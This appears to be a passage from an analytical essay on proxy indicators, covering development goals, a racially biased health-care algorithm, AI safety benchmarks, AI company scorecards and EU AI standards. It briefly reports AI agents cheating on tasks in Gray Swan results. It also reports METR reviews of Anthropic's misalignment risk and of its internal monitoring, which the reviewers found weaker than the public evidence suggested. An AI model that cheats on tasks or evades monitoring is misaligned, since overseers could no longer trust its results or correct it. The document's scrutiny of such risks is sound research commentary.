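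FAO has since partly fixed this problem. It began publishing more than 20 other indicators in 2012, including food price swings, and it developed a survey of people's own experience of hunger (Small Planet Institute, 2013). The SDGs use this survey alongside the calorie estimate.

### Children on the register

Governments made an even broader promise on education. In Jomtien, Thailand, 155 governments took part in a 1990 conference that launched a program called Education for All. A second conference, in Dakar, Senegal, in April 2000, set six goals, including early childhood education, adult literacy, free schooling of good quality and measurable improvements in what people learned.

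The MDG target, set out the following year, was for all children to be able to complete primary school. The main indicators were the share of primary-age children enrolled in school and the share of first-graders who reached the last grade. The UN also tracked literacy among young people and, under a separate goal, the ratio of girls to boys.

In *Education targets, indicators and a post-2015 development agenda*, Unterhalter (2013) traces this choice partly to the available data. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, had a new statistics institute that could calculate enrollment and completion from school records and compare countries. Tests of learning existed, including one that had covered southern and eastern Africa since 1995, but officials may have thought them too untried. The World Bank also had a strong influence. In the 1990s it concluded that primary schooling gave a better return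 on investment than secondary or higher education, so it wanted donors to fund primary schooling.

Early childhood education, adult literacy and the quality of teaching disappeared from the targets. Even attendance was missing, although UNICEF already collected figures on it. A girl who registers in September and stops coming in October can remain enrolled all year. In countries that pay schools for each registered pupil, the head teacher has a financial reason to keep her on the list but none to find out whether she can read.

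The number of primary-age children out of school fell from 108 million in 1999 to 61 million in 2011, and Unterhalter rightly calls this an achievement to celebrate. But when an independent project in Senegal tested children from 526 households in 2012, 88 percent of those in poor living conditions failed, as did 76 percent of those in good ones. The results show that enrollment was a poor guide to learning, even for children from better-off homes, though we can't tell from a single round of tests whether rapid expansion had lowered standards.

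National averages can also hide large differences. Enrollment in Ghana rose from 67 to 84 percent between 1999 and 2010. Ghanaians aged 17 to 22 in 2008 averaged 7.9 years of schooling, but the poorest fifth averaged only 4.2. Unterhalter uses these figures to question the success story of the Millennium Development Goals, but most of these young people would have been due to start school before the goals existed. The figures are better evidence for measuring poor children's schooling separately than for blaming the goals.

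The indicator's effect on spending is also hard to isolate. Aid to primary education roughly doubled after 2002 and peaked at $5.8 billion in 2009–10. Aid to secondary education grew faster, but only from $117 million to $426 million. Donors already favored primary schools in the 1990s, and that preference helped create the indicator, which then seems to have reinforced it.

### What remained of the Cairo program

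In reproductive health, the substitute was not even easy to measure. At a 1994 conference in Cairo, 179 countries adopted a program that treated sexual and reproductive health as a human right, according to *Monitoring maternal and newborn health outcomes globally*. Its targets included universal access to reproductive health services. The original MDG on the subject had a single target, to reduce the maternal mortality ratio by three quarters between 1990 and 2015. The ratio is the number of women who die from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth per 100,000 live births.

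Family planning dropped out, along with much else that the Cairo program had said about women's choices and dignity. In ECDPM's *MDG Strengths as Weaknesses*, Fukuda-Parr says the reproductive health agenda was deliberately left out. *From Transforming Power to Counting Numbers* (Yamin and Boulanger, 2013) describes substantial political opposition to the later target on universal access to reproductive health, which was added only after supporters had lobbied for years. Governments are divided over contraception and sexual rights, but hardly any object to saving mothers' lives, so the maternal mortality ratio was a convenient measure for them to agree on.

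The maternal mortality ratio is difficult to use for managing a health service. Suppose a country's true ratio is 300 deaths per 100,000 births, and a survey covers 10,000 births. The survey should find about 30 deaths, but chance alone could easily make it 20 or 40, giving an estimate anywhere from 200 to 400. A health minister could not tell from these results whether the ratio had fallen by 5 percent in a year. Many poor countries also lack reliable records of why women die.

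UN agencies and researchers responded by building increasingly sophisticated models to estimate the ratio from poor data. According to Yamin and Boulanger, the systems that health services need for their own planning were often neglected. Funding for maternal and child health went overwhelmingly to separate programs, such as vaccination and skilled attendance at births, at the expense of national health systems. Skilled attendance does save lives, but a woman who wanted contraception, or wanted to refuse it, could gain little from a program designed to reduce deaths in childbirth.

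Yamin and Boulanger would have preferred indicators of what governments do, such as whether women can get emergency care during childbirth. Officials can check this every year in every district. This indicator would still be a proxy, because a hospital can have an operating theater but turn away women who can't pay.

### The cost of care and the need for it

In the MDG cases, nobody can say exactly how far the proxy differed from the goal. The gap can be measured more precisely for the health-care software that predicted cost instead of need, because researchers had data on both for the same patients. In their 2019 study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined records from a large American hospital, where patients with scores in the top 3 percent automatically qualified for extra care.

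The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed a problem. But among patients with scores at the cutoff, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Their care had cost about $1,800 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers calculated that if the hospital had selected equally sick patients regardless of race, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

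The researchers then worked with the company that made the software, which found the same problem in its own records of about 3.7 million patients. When they changed the software to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84 percent. Because this was a test on past records, it showed that hospitals would choose different patients, but not whether those patients would recover. The repair was still unusually clear because the fault was in what the company had set the software to predict, so the new version could use much the same data and methods.

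### Proxies in AI safety benchmarks

Researchers have no record of the harm an AI model does that is comparable to a patient's medical record. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found what they call a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Researchers first use a set of prompts to represent safety, then use a score for the model's answers to represent how it handles the situations in those prompts. For example, a benchmark might test safety with 500 requests for help with crimes and score the model by the percentage it refuses.

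People can lose part of the goal at both steps. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues classified, 81 percent cover only risks that the designers already knew about, and 68 percent rely on single exchanges, although real users can press a model for hours. At the scoring step, 79 percent use mainly or only pass-or-fail scores. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines between levels. Because Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand, they say their exact counts are best read as trends.

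They suggest one way to bring a score closer to what happens in use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

In the paper's example, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real conversations, requests about self-harm made up 0.05 percent of the total and those involving hate 0.14 percent. Multiplying these frequencies by the share of test requests the model didn't refuse gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million and 69 involving hate, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates. But the formula treats every answer as equally harmful, and one bad answer about suicide may matter more than many insults.

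Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the required standard in 12.5 percent of their replies. But the researchers estimated that American teenagers had 46,200 such conversations a month with OpenAI's model and 2,300 with Anthropic's, because far more of them use ChatGPT. These estimates depend on rough assumptions about use. A public health official would want to know about the difference, but it would be unfair to call OpenAI's model less safe because it is popular.

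#### Whether safety scores follow capability

A safety benchmark can also accidentally measure general ability. Richard Ren and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of dozens of models a capability score that combined its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed that score. Several followed it very closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A model has to know the right answers to do well on TruthfulQA, so a developer could raise the score just by training a larger model, and then describe the result as progress on safety.

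The pattern was different for some other benchmarks. More capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, for instance, because they knew more biology and chemistry. Yu and colleagues similarly note that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, including tasks that could help someone build a weapon.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models really tell people fewer falsehoods, their users are better off whatever the reason. But the score can't show that a company's safety work achieved anything. To show that, researchers would have to compare models of similar ability, or the same model before and after safety training.

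Later results suggest that the most capable models are not always the safest. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, led on capability but not on safety. Gray Swan's cheating rates are harder to interpret, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's low rates could reflect either better safety training or more capable agents that have less need to cheat.

### When a proxy works

Doctors have some of the best-tested proxies, because they can check them against illness and death. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, and doctors treat it mainly to prevent strokes and heart disease. Ettehad and colleagues (2016) combined the results of 123 trials of blood pressure treatment, which had more than 600,000 participants in total. Each reduction of 10 points in systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, cut strokes by about 27 percent and deaths by 13 percent. Because doctors lowered patients' blood pressure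 deliberately, the trials tested whether lowering it prevents deaths, as well as whether people with lower blood pressure live longer.

Patients have died because doctors overlooked this distinction. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but having fewer irregular beats after treatment didn't mean a lower risk of death. When researchers later compared two of these drugs with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

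A proxy's link to the goal should therefore be tested, including by changing the proxy to see whether the goal changes too. The link should also hold for everyone the proxy will affect. Cost predicts illness reasonably well for patients as a whole, but the health-care software failed because the relationship was different for Black patients.

The link between a proxy and what it stands for needs rechecking after people start using the proxy, partly because they may find ways to raise a score without doing what it was meant to encourage. Researchers kept checking this link for blood pressure drugs. In 2000 they stopped part of a large American trial because patients taking doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often as those taking an older drug, although the two groups had similar blood pressure. Doctors continued to measure blood pressure but learned not to judge a drug by that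 alone.

Education officials could do something similar by testing a random sample of pupils every year. If enrollment rose and reading didn't, they would know that enrollment was no longer enough to measure learning. The SDGs now include the share of children who reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics. For an AI benchmark, a company could randomly sample real conversations to check whether a model with a better refusal score gives fewer harmful answers. It would have to repeat this for each new model. Outsiders mostly can't run the check because the companies hold the conversations.

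Researchers need an independent record of the goal to test a proxy against. Medical researchers can check a proxy for survival against death certificates, but there is no similar record of violations of dignity. If people can't agree on what counts as a violation, researchers can't test a proxy for dignity.

How good a proxy has to be also depends on its use. Fukuda-Parr and Yamin, in *Lessons for Setting Targets and Selecting Indicators*, distinguish figures that mobilize public support from those that guide programs. Campaigners need something simple and memorable, and the maternal mortality ratio served them well even when estimates were rough. A health minister deciding where to send midwives next year needs to know which districts lack emergency care.

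## What scores miss when data are missing

Health ministers often don't know which districts lack emergency care because nobody has collected the data. Statisticians call this a data gap, meaning a missing, outdated or withheld observation that an indicator needs. The cause here is probably a shortage of money or staff, but an AI company can also create a gap by leaving a question unanswered. Whoever calculates the score has to decide how to treat the missing value, and that decision can affect the score as much as the facts do.

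### Three tiers of readiness

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are a large test of adopting indicators before the data exist. Governments negotiated 17 goals and 169 targets, and statisticians had to find more than 230 indicators for them. The Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), a UN group of national statisticians, sorts these indicators into three tiers.

A tier I indicator has a clear concept and an internationally established method, and in every region where it is relevant, at least half the countries, with at least half the population, regularly produce the data. A tier II indicator has a method, but too few countries produce the data. A tier III indicator has no established method yet. A few indicators have parts in different tiers.

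| | At adoption | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tier I: agreed method, enough countries | 83 | 165 |
| Tier II: agreed method, too few countries | 59 | 61 |
| Tier III: no agreed method | 83 | 0 |
| Mixed | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 230 | 234 |

The UN therefore started with equal numbers of indicators that were ready to use and indicators that had no agreed method of measurement. Every indicator now has an agreed method, according to the UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era*. IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026) credits the goals with speeding up new international standards, including those for measuring violence against children and deaths in conflict. The UN's SDG database grew from about 330,000 records in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2026.

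The IAEG-SDGs review may favor the framework, since many of the review's authors helped to set it up. But the counts are easy to check, and they are the best evidence so far that requiring a figure leads people to work out how to produce it. The review also concedes that the framework has proved too complex for many countries.

### What the UN still can't see

Even a tier I indicator, which has an agreed method, can lack figures for almost half the countries in a region. The UN Statistics Division reports that the share of indicators with good country coverage has risen from about a third to almost 70 percent. Coverage is best for subjects such as health, water and energy. For gender equality, cities, climate action, and peace and justice, fewer than a third of the indicators have enough data to show a trend.

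A country needs only two figures since 2015 to count as having trend data. One that surveyed violence against women in 2016 and 2019 would qualify, although its surveys would not show what had happened since the pandemic. The MDGs left out democracy and minority rights, partly because the data were poor. The SDGs included peace and justice, but ten years later data on them are still sparse.

Disaggregation, or breaking a figure down by group, is even weaker. Many countries can't separate their statistics by income, education, disability or migration status. Only 29 percent of the countries that answered a UN question on the subject had statistical programs for people displaced within their own borders, compared with more than 70 percent for young people and for people with disabilities.

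Small samples cause much of the difficulty. Suppose a survey of 10,000 adults finds that about half have enough to eat, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. If 2 percent of the population is displaced, the survey reaches only about 200 displaced people, and the margin for them is about seven points. Splitting them into men and women widens it to about ten. A household survey may also miss people in camps altogether. The government could interview many more displaced people, but that costs money.

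Aid from donor governments fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and the UN Statistics Division expects more cuts in 2026. Statistical offices in low- and middle-income countries say funding cuts are already affecting household surveys and SDG monitoring. Of the 135 countries with a national statistical plan under way in 2025, 59 percent had fully funded it. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 15 percent of countries reported full funding.

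New gaps will therefore appear mostly in poor countries, and this can distort the overall figures. Suppose four countries of equal size have poverty rates of 10, 10, 20 and 60 percent, for an average of 25 percent. If the poorest country can no longer afford its survey and drops out, the average falls to about 13 percent, even though poverty hasn't changed in any of the four. International agencies often prevent this by estimating the missing figure, but then the poorest country's result comes from a model instead of a survey. The UN Statistics Division worries that AI systems will fill such gaps less carefully, answering questions about these countries with invented or outdated numbers that look official.

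### Principles without measures

Many AI principles have hardly any measures. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) tried to count the measures for each principle in *Measuring What Matters*, which shares its main title with Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks. They looked for peer-reviewed papers that proposed a way to measure any of the eleven principles in the 2019 survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena. They searched two databases of computing research, followed up citations and asked experts for suggestions, and found 257 papers containing 791 measures.

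| Principle | Measures | Share of all 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| The other seven principles together | 79 | about 10% |

About 90 percent of the measures belong to the first four principles, though a few count under more than one. Of the other seven principles, sustainability has 17 measures and the remaining six have about ten each. Yet two of those six, responsibility and non-maleficence, were more common than privacy in the guidelines that the 2019 survey covered. Differences in labeling explain some of this. A test of whether a chatbot helps with crimes concerns avoiding harm, but the review could have missed it if the test's designers never used the word "non-maleficence".

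Cost probably explains some of the imbalance too. A researcher can compare a model's error rates for two groups without recruiting anyone, and 87.5 percent of the fairness measures assess only the model or its output. All the measures of dignity, autonomy and solidarity assess how people interact with a system, which usually requires recruiting people to answer questions.

Only 213 of the measures, or 26.9 percent, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Without one, a developer who learns that her model's explanations score 0.7 for stability can't tell whether to fix them. Most of the criteria concerned fairness and required some kind of equality between groups. Exact equality is rare, so developers fall back on rules of thumb such as the four-fifths rule. The criteria for transparency were vaguer; one was that good explanations should be "sparse", without specifying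 how sparse. Rismani and colleagues accept that a suitable threshold depends on the context, but few of the papers discussed how to choose one.

They also found no case in which researchers had linked a measurement of one component, such as a model or a data set, to harm that users later experienced. For example, a measure called HONEST gives the share of a model's sentence completions that contain hurtful language, but it does not involve asking anyone who read them. To make the connection, researchers would have to track models with high and low scores once they were in use and compare what happened to their users. That takes time, and almost none of the measures were designed to track anything over time, apart from a few on energy use and emissions.

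The review is dated. Its database search ended in August 2023 and the researchers stopped collecting papers in February 2024, so nearly all of them are from 2023 or earlier, before most research on chatbots. ImpactBench alone has more metrics than the whole review, and a new count would probably find much more on autonomy and well-being.

The gap between measurements and experienced harm is less likely to have closed as much, because ImpactBench uses simulated people. Research outside computing has sometimes done better, as with the 2019 study of health-care software.

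### Companies that did not answer

Companies usually have the missing information and could provide it. The Future of Life Institute emailed its survey to nine companies in April 2026 to cover subjects on which they publish little. Sixteen of the 35 questions were about whistleblowing, and others covered outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer, although xAI had answered earlier surveys.

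The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places in the AI Safety Index, with an average score of 1.83, while the other four averaged 0.58. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, or their answers may have earned them extra credit. Answering is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit directly. But answering doesn't seem to help a company much if it has little to report. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their overall scores were almost identical.

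Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate" on governance, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. That absence could mean that employees had nothing to complain about or that they were too frightened to complain.

Even when companies complete its survey, the Future of Life Institute can't verify their answers and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says it is hard to distinguish a company that hides good practices from one that has none. It chose its indicators partly to avoid these difficulties. For instance, companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the grading sheet omits the subject instead of showing a blank.

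Openness can count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models, and it said the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Future of Life Institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks before such use. The other companies may do the same or worse, but they disclosed nothing comparable for reviewers to criticize.

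### What METR learned from inside

A company can close some of these gaps by letting outsiders see confidential material. METR, a research organization that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, has done several assessments of this kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. All of them had also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, so the pilot added nothing about the four other companies that had not.

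In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

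Inside access made the biggest difference on monitoring. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone grading the company from public documents could have agreed with METR about the overall risk and still rated its monitoring too highly. This is only one case, but it shows that what a company withholds can differ from what it publishes.

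Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied on a single document that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut parts of it, though it cut nothing.

METR saw much more for two publications in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI could take over much of the work of AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have already crossed its own early warning threshold. In the second publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions,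 and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore get a better-informed opinion but can't check most of the evidence behind it. They have to trust METR, much as investors in the 1920s had to trust their accountants. That may be reasonable when the withheld information is dangerous or commercially valuable. Outside review can also improve the public documents. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its earlier review of Anthropic's February report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes anticipated in the update.

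### How to score a blank

Most scorecard publishers lack inside access, so they need a rule for missing answers. Suppose a scorecard has ten indicators, each worth one point. Company A discloses its results on all ten and meets six. Company B discloses five and meets all five.

| Treatment of missing items | Company A | Company B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 6/10 = 60% | 5/10 = 50% | A |
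| Ignore them | 6/10 = 60% | 5/5 = 100% | B |
| Show the possible range | 60% | 50% to 100% | Unclear |

Counting missing items as zero assumes that B fails everything it hasn't disclosed. If B meets one of the five missing items, it ties with A, and if it meets two, it is ahead. If each missing item has a probability q of being met, B's expected score is 50 + 50q percent, which is higher than A's whenever q is above 0.2. If B had chosen at random which five items to disclose, its perfect record on those would be a good reason to expect it to do well on the others.

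Companies don't withhold results at random, and B may have left out exactly the five that would make it look bad. Ignoring blanks rewards this. Company A could raise its score from 60 to 100 percent just by withdrawing its four failures. Counting blanks as zero removes that incentive, but it gives A no credit for disclosing its failures, since A would also have scored 60 percent if it had withheld them.

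A publisher could deal with this by giving separate figures for disclosure and for performance on the items disclosed. A would get 100 percent for disclosure and 60 percent for performance, and B would get 50 and 100. The Foundation Model Transparency Index in effect publishes only the disclosure figure. It is right to count a blank as zero there, because the Index measures whether companies disclose. In a scorecard presented as a measure of safety, counting a blank as zero means guessing what the company does in private.

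Statisticians sometimes fill a blank with an estimate. If companies similar to B meet two in five of the missing items, B could get two more points and a score of 70 percent. This is often sensible for a national total, where errors in different places may partly cancel out. It is harder to defend for a single company, because its score would depend partly on its competitors' conduct instead of its own.

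The range is the most accurate of these answers, though it can be uncomfortably wide. For example, the UN Statistics Division reports that 15 percent of SDG targets are on track, but this covers only the 139 targets with enough trend data. If none of the other 30 is on track, the share for all 169 is about 12 percent, and if all of them are, it is about 30 percent. The true figure is probably closer to 12 percent, since data are scarcest for subjects where governments have put in less effort, but nobody can confirm that without the missing data.

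### Who should pay for the gap

Each way of scoring missing data favors somebody. Counting blanks as zero is fair to Company A and to customers who need evidence before they trust a product, but it can be unfair to a small developer without staff to fill in forms, or to a company that can't describe its security without helping thieves. It can also penalize companies for the legal system they work in. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they respond to regulators instead, so it gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules.

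Ignoring blanks spares companies a lower score for practices they don't disclose, but it also overlooks the people those practices might harm. Country scores have the same problem. If a government has no figures on displaced people, a score that ignores the gap will describe the country as if no one there were displaced.

When data are missing, it seems reasonable to ask who could have supplied them. An AI company knows whether it tested a model before its staff began using it, and it can usually answer easily, so counting its silence as a failure is defensible. The 1978 hiring guidelines treat employers with missing records similarly. Questions that don't apply should not count toward the total, as critics of the first transparency index wanted for BLOOM-Z. If publishing an answer would be dangerous, an assessor like METR could see it privately and report whether the company meets the standard.

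A regulator who needs a yes or no could start from the range. If the pass mark is 55 percent, A passes and B's result is undecided. To pass, B has to show that it meets just one of the five missing items. The regulator could give B a month to do so before counting the missing items as failures.

Missing data should be treated differently when a statistical office has lost the money for its household survey. Counting the blanks as failures would punish a country for being poor and might discourage donors who want to support successful governments. The score should instead be reported as a wide range, and the office should get money for a survey if possible.

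## Who chooses the indicators

A statistical office can leave an answer blank only if someone has chosen to ask the question. Choosing the questions may influence a score more than answering them, and the public rarely knows who chose them.

### A dollar a day

In the Millennium Declaration of 2000, governments promised to reduce poverty, hunger, disease and deaths in childbirth. They set numerical targets for several of these, and for poverty they also wrote the income threshold into the text, promising to halve the proportion of people "whose income is less than one dollar a day".

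The line came from a 1990 World Bank report, for which the economist Martin Ravallion and his colleagues compared poverty lines from 33 countries, adjusting for what money could buy in each. Several of the poorest countries had lines of about $31 a month. Anyone below that level was poor even by the standards of a very poor country, so few governments could object that the line was too generous. It was also easy to remember. Donor governments in the OECD used it in 1996 for their goal of halving extreme poverty, and Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, repeated the goal in his report for the 2000 summit. By then the Bank had been publishing estimates for a decade, so governments were adopting a figure that the Bank already knew how to produce.

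They had alternatives, including a poverty index that the UN Development Programme had introduced in 1997, based on early death, illiteracy, and lack of clean water and health services. If the Declaration had used that index, a government could have reduced measured poverty by building schools and clinics. The dollar line counted only money, so a family with $1.10 a day for each member wasn't counted as extremely poor even if the nearest clinic was two days' walk away.

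The Bank also kept control of the poverty line. In 2008 it moved the line to $1.25 a day, using better price data, and its estimate of the number of extremely poor people rose from just under 1 billion to 1.4 billion. It revised the figures for earlier years too, so the estimated rate of progress hardly changed. The economists had good reasons for the revision, but no government had voted on it.

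### Negotiators first, statisticians second

Critics complained that donors and UN officials had drawn up the Millennium Development Goals, so governments negotiated the next set themselves. Statisticians advised the governments throughout but had no formal role in setting the targets. They wrote 29 notes on what could be measured, and statistical offices in 70 countries assessed a list of 304 possible indicators. By the time the offices gave their assessments in early 2015, the negotiators had more or less settled the text and did not want to reopen it.

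In March 2026, a task team of IAEG-SDGs, the UN's expert group on the SDG indicators, reported that only about 30 percent of the 169 SDG targets state a numerical level to reach. Target 16.5, for example, is to "substantially reduce corruption and bribery in all their forms". A government that cuts bribery by 5 percent can claim to be meeting this target, and its opponents can dispute the claim because the target doesn't say how much counts as "substantially".

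The expert group had nine months from its first meeting in June 2015 to produce a complete set of indicators. Between August and December, it received more than 12,000 comments from over 400 organizations.

The group's job was technical, but governments and agencies put pressure on it. Some members had instructions from their own governments to oppose politically sensitive indicators. UN agencies sometimes went to national ministries to win support for indicators that the group's statisticians considered unsound. Civil society organizations could attend only as observers. At the early meetings, they had to prepare joint statements with academics and businesses for the end of each session, which left them no room to disagree with each other. They nevertheless helped win an indicator on deaths in armed conflict, which governments at war have reason to dislike. The IAEG-SDGs review says the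 political pressure eased as people got used to working together, and later meetings were more open.

#### What the statisticians decided

The negotiators had ruled that the indicators must not reinterpret the targets. MacFeely (2020), who was a statistician at the UN's trade and development agency, explains in *Measuring the Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* that this rule was impossible to obey. For example, one target calls for reducing "illicit" financial flows, and statisticians had to decide whether this covers companies that shift profits to low-tax countries, which is often legal.

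Suppose smugglers and corrupt officials move $2 billion out of a country each year, and companies shift $6 billion in profits. A new tax law then halves the profit shifting, while the flows from smuggling and corruption grow to $3 billion. Whether the government is succeeding or failing depends on whether profit shifting counts as illicit. If it does, the illicit total falls from $8 billion to $6 billion. If it doesn't, the total rises from $2 billion to $3 billion.

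One target in the UN's 2030 Agenda calls for global "macroeconomic stability", a term that economists define in different ways. Statisticians agreed to measure it with several figures. Their choice of figures would favor one school of economics if inflation and public debt dominated, and another if unemployment was given equal weight. MacFeely concludes that the indicators define the Agenda as well as measure it.

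Politicians also wanted one indicator per target, which forced statisticians to drop parts of the targets. Under Target 17.19, countries are meant to develop measures of progress beyond GDP and to help poor countries improve their statistics. No single indicator could cover both. MacFeely estimates that measuring all the targets properly would have taken nearly 500 indicators, about twice as many as the UN adopted.

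The political scientist Koerber objects to the whole arrangement in *Eyes on the data*. Every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the expert group had members from only 28 countries, and those with large statistical offices had an advantage in technical arguments. The group did its detailed work in closed sessions. Diplomats attended the first meeting, in New York, which ended in a "shouting match", and Koerber says the group has avoided meeting there since.

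Koerber thinks these flaws are an important reason the world is missing the goals. This is hard to accept on the evidence given, because a pandemic interrupted the same period and there is no comparison with similar goals whose indicators were better chosen. It is more convincing that a government will find it easier to ignore a bad result on an indicator it had no part in choosing, though some governments have tried to block indicators because they expected people to notice the results.

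### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The European Union's AI Act divides the work similarly. Politicians agreed on broad requirements and left most of the detail to a technical committee. The Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The bank with the loan model would therefore have to use "sufficiently representative" data and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no threshold for either.

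Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. The European Commission asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the matching requirement in the Act. The bank could choose another method, but it would have to prove that its method met the requirement. Most companies will probably prefer the standard.

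The national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC have the votes. They send experts to the committee, and these experts usually need an employer to pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted the committee's members in January 2025 and found that just over half worked for companies or consultancies and about a tenth represented civil society. The EU funds a few organizations to speak for consumers, workers and the environment in standards work, but these can comment but not vote. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee in its first years, had also helped lead the AI Ethics Impact Group, whose table produced the bank's transparency grades.

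Company engineers can help write standards because they know which tests work, and a standard protects people only if companies can carry it out. But engineers also have an interest in requirements that a company can meet with paperwork. A standard could require the bank to record how it checked that its data were representative, or to show that its error rates are acceptable for each group of applicants. Both would be reasonable readings of the Act, but the first would be much cheaper. A consumer group with one expert would struggle to follow every working group closely enough to notice such choices.

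The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their approval procedure, and a draft standard on quality management went out for public comment. The next month, the Commission cited the lack of standards when it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as loan scoring.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules that took effect in August 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute estimated that European standards for these models would arrive in August 2027 or later. Until then, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, academics and civil society. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;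 loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have more discretion over other risks, such as large-scale discrimination, which they identify through a process set out in the code.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position.

### Ranking countries with old data

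People who rank countries on AI have usually chosen indicators without any such procedure. *Global indicators and AI policy* (Erkkilä, 2023) examined seven indexes that their publishers presented as measures of how well countries or cities were prepared for AI. Four were established indexes of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital, and the other three were new and specific to AI.

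The new indices contained little about AI. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, had 42 indicators, and Erkkilä found that only three concerned AI itself: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many AI startups worth over $1 billion it had, and how many AI research papers it produced. The rest came from existing data on matters such as internet access and the quality of government. The Global Cities AI Readiness Index had no AI-specific indicators. It described cities largely with national figures, including the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which the Bank later abandoned because of data irregularities. By contrast, Tortoise, which published the Global AI Index, took 72 percent of its data from companies and could count things like AI engineers on LinkedIn and AI software projects on GitHub.

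This is the inertia Merry described, in which a new idea takes on an old meaning because it is measured with old data. A country could improve its "AI readiness" score by attracting skilled immigrants, founding startups and opening government data, all of which older competitiveness indexes already encouraged. Giving people a way to challenge an automated decision added little to the score.

In 2020 Oxford Insights tested a separate index of responsible AI use in 34 countries, based on inclusivity, accountability, transparency and privacy. The United States and the United Kingdom, which were near the top of its main ranking, did poorly. The firm left responsible use out of the 2021 ranking and said it would publish it as a separate project. It had already explained that many of the values were "hard to quantify" and that global data were scarce. Those are fair reasons, but Erkkilä points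 out that including the results could have changed the main ranking significantly.

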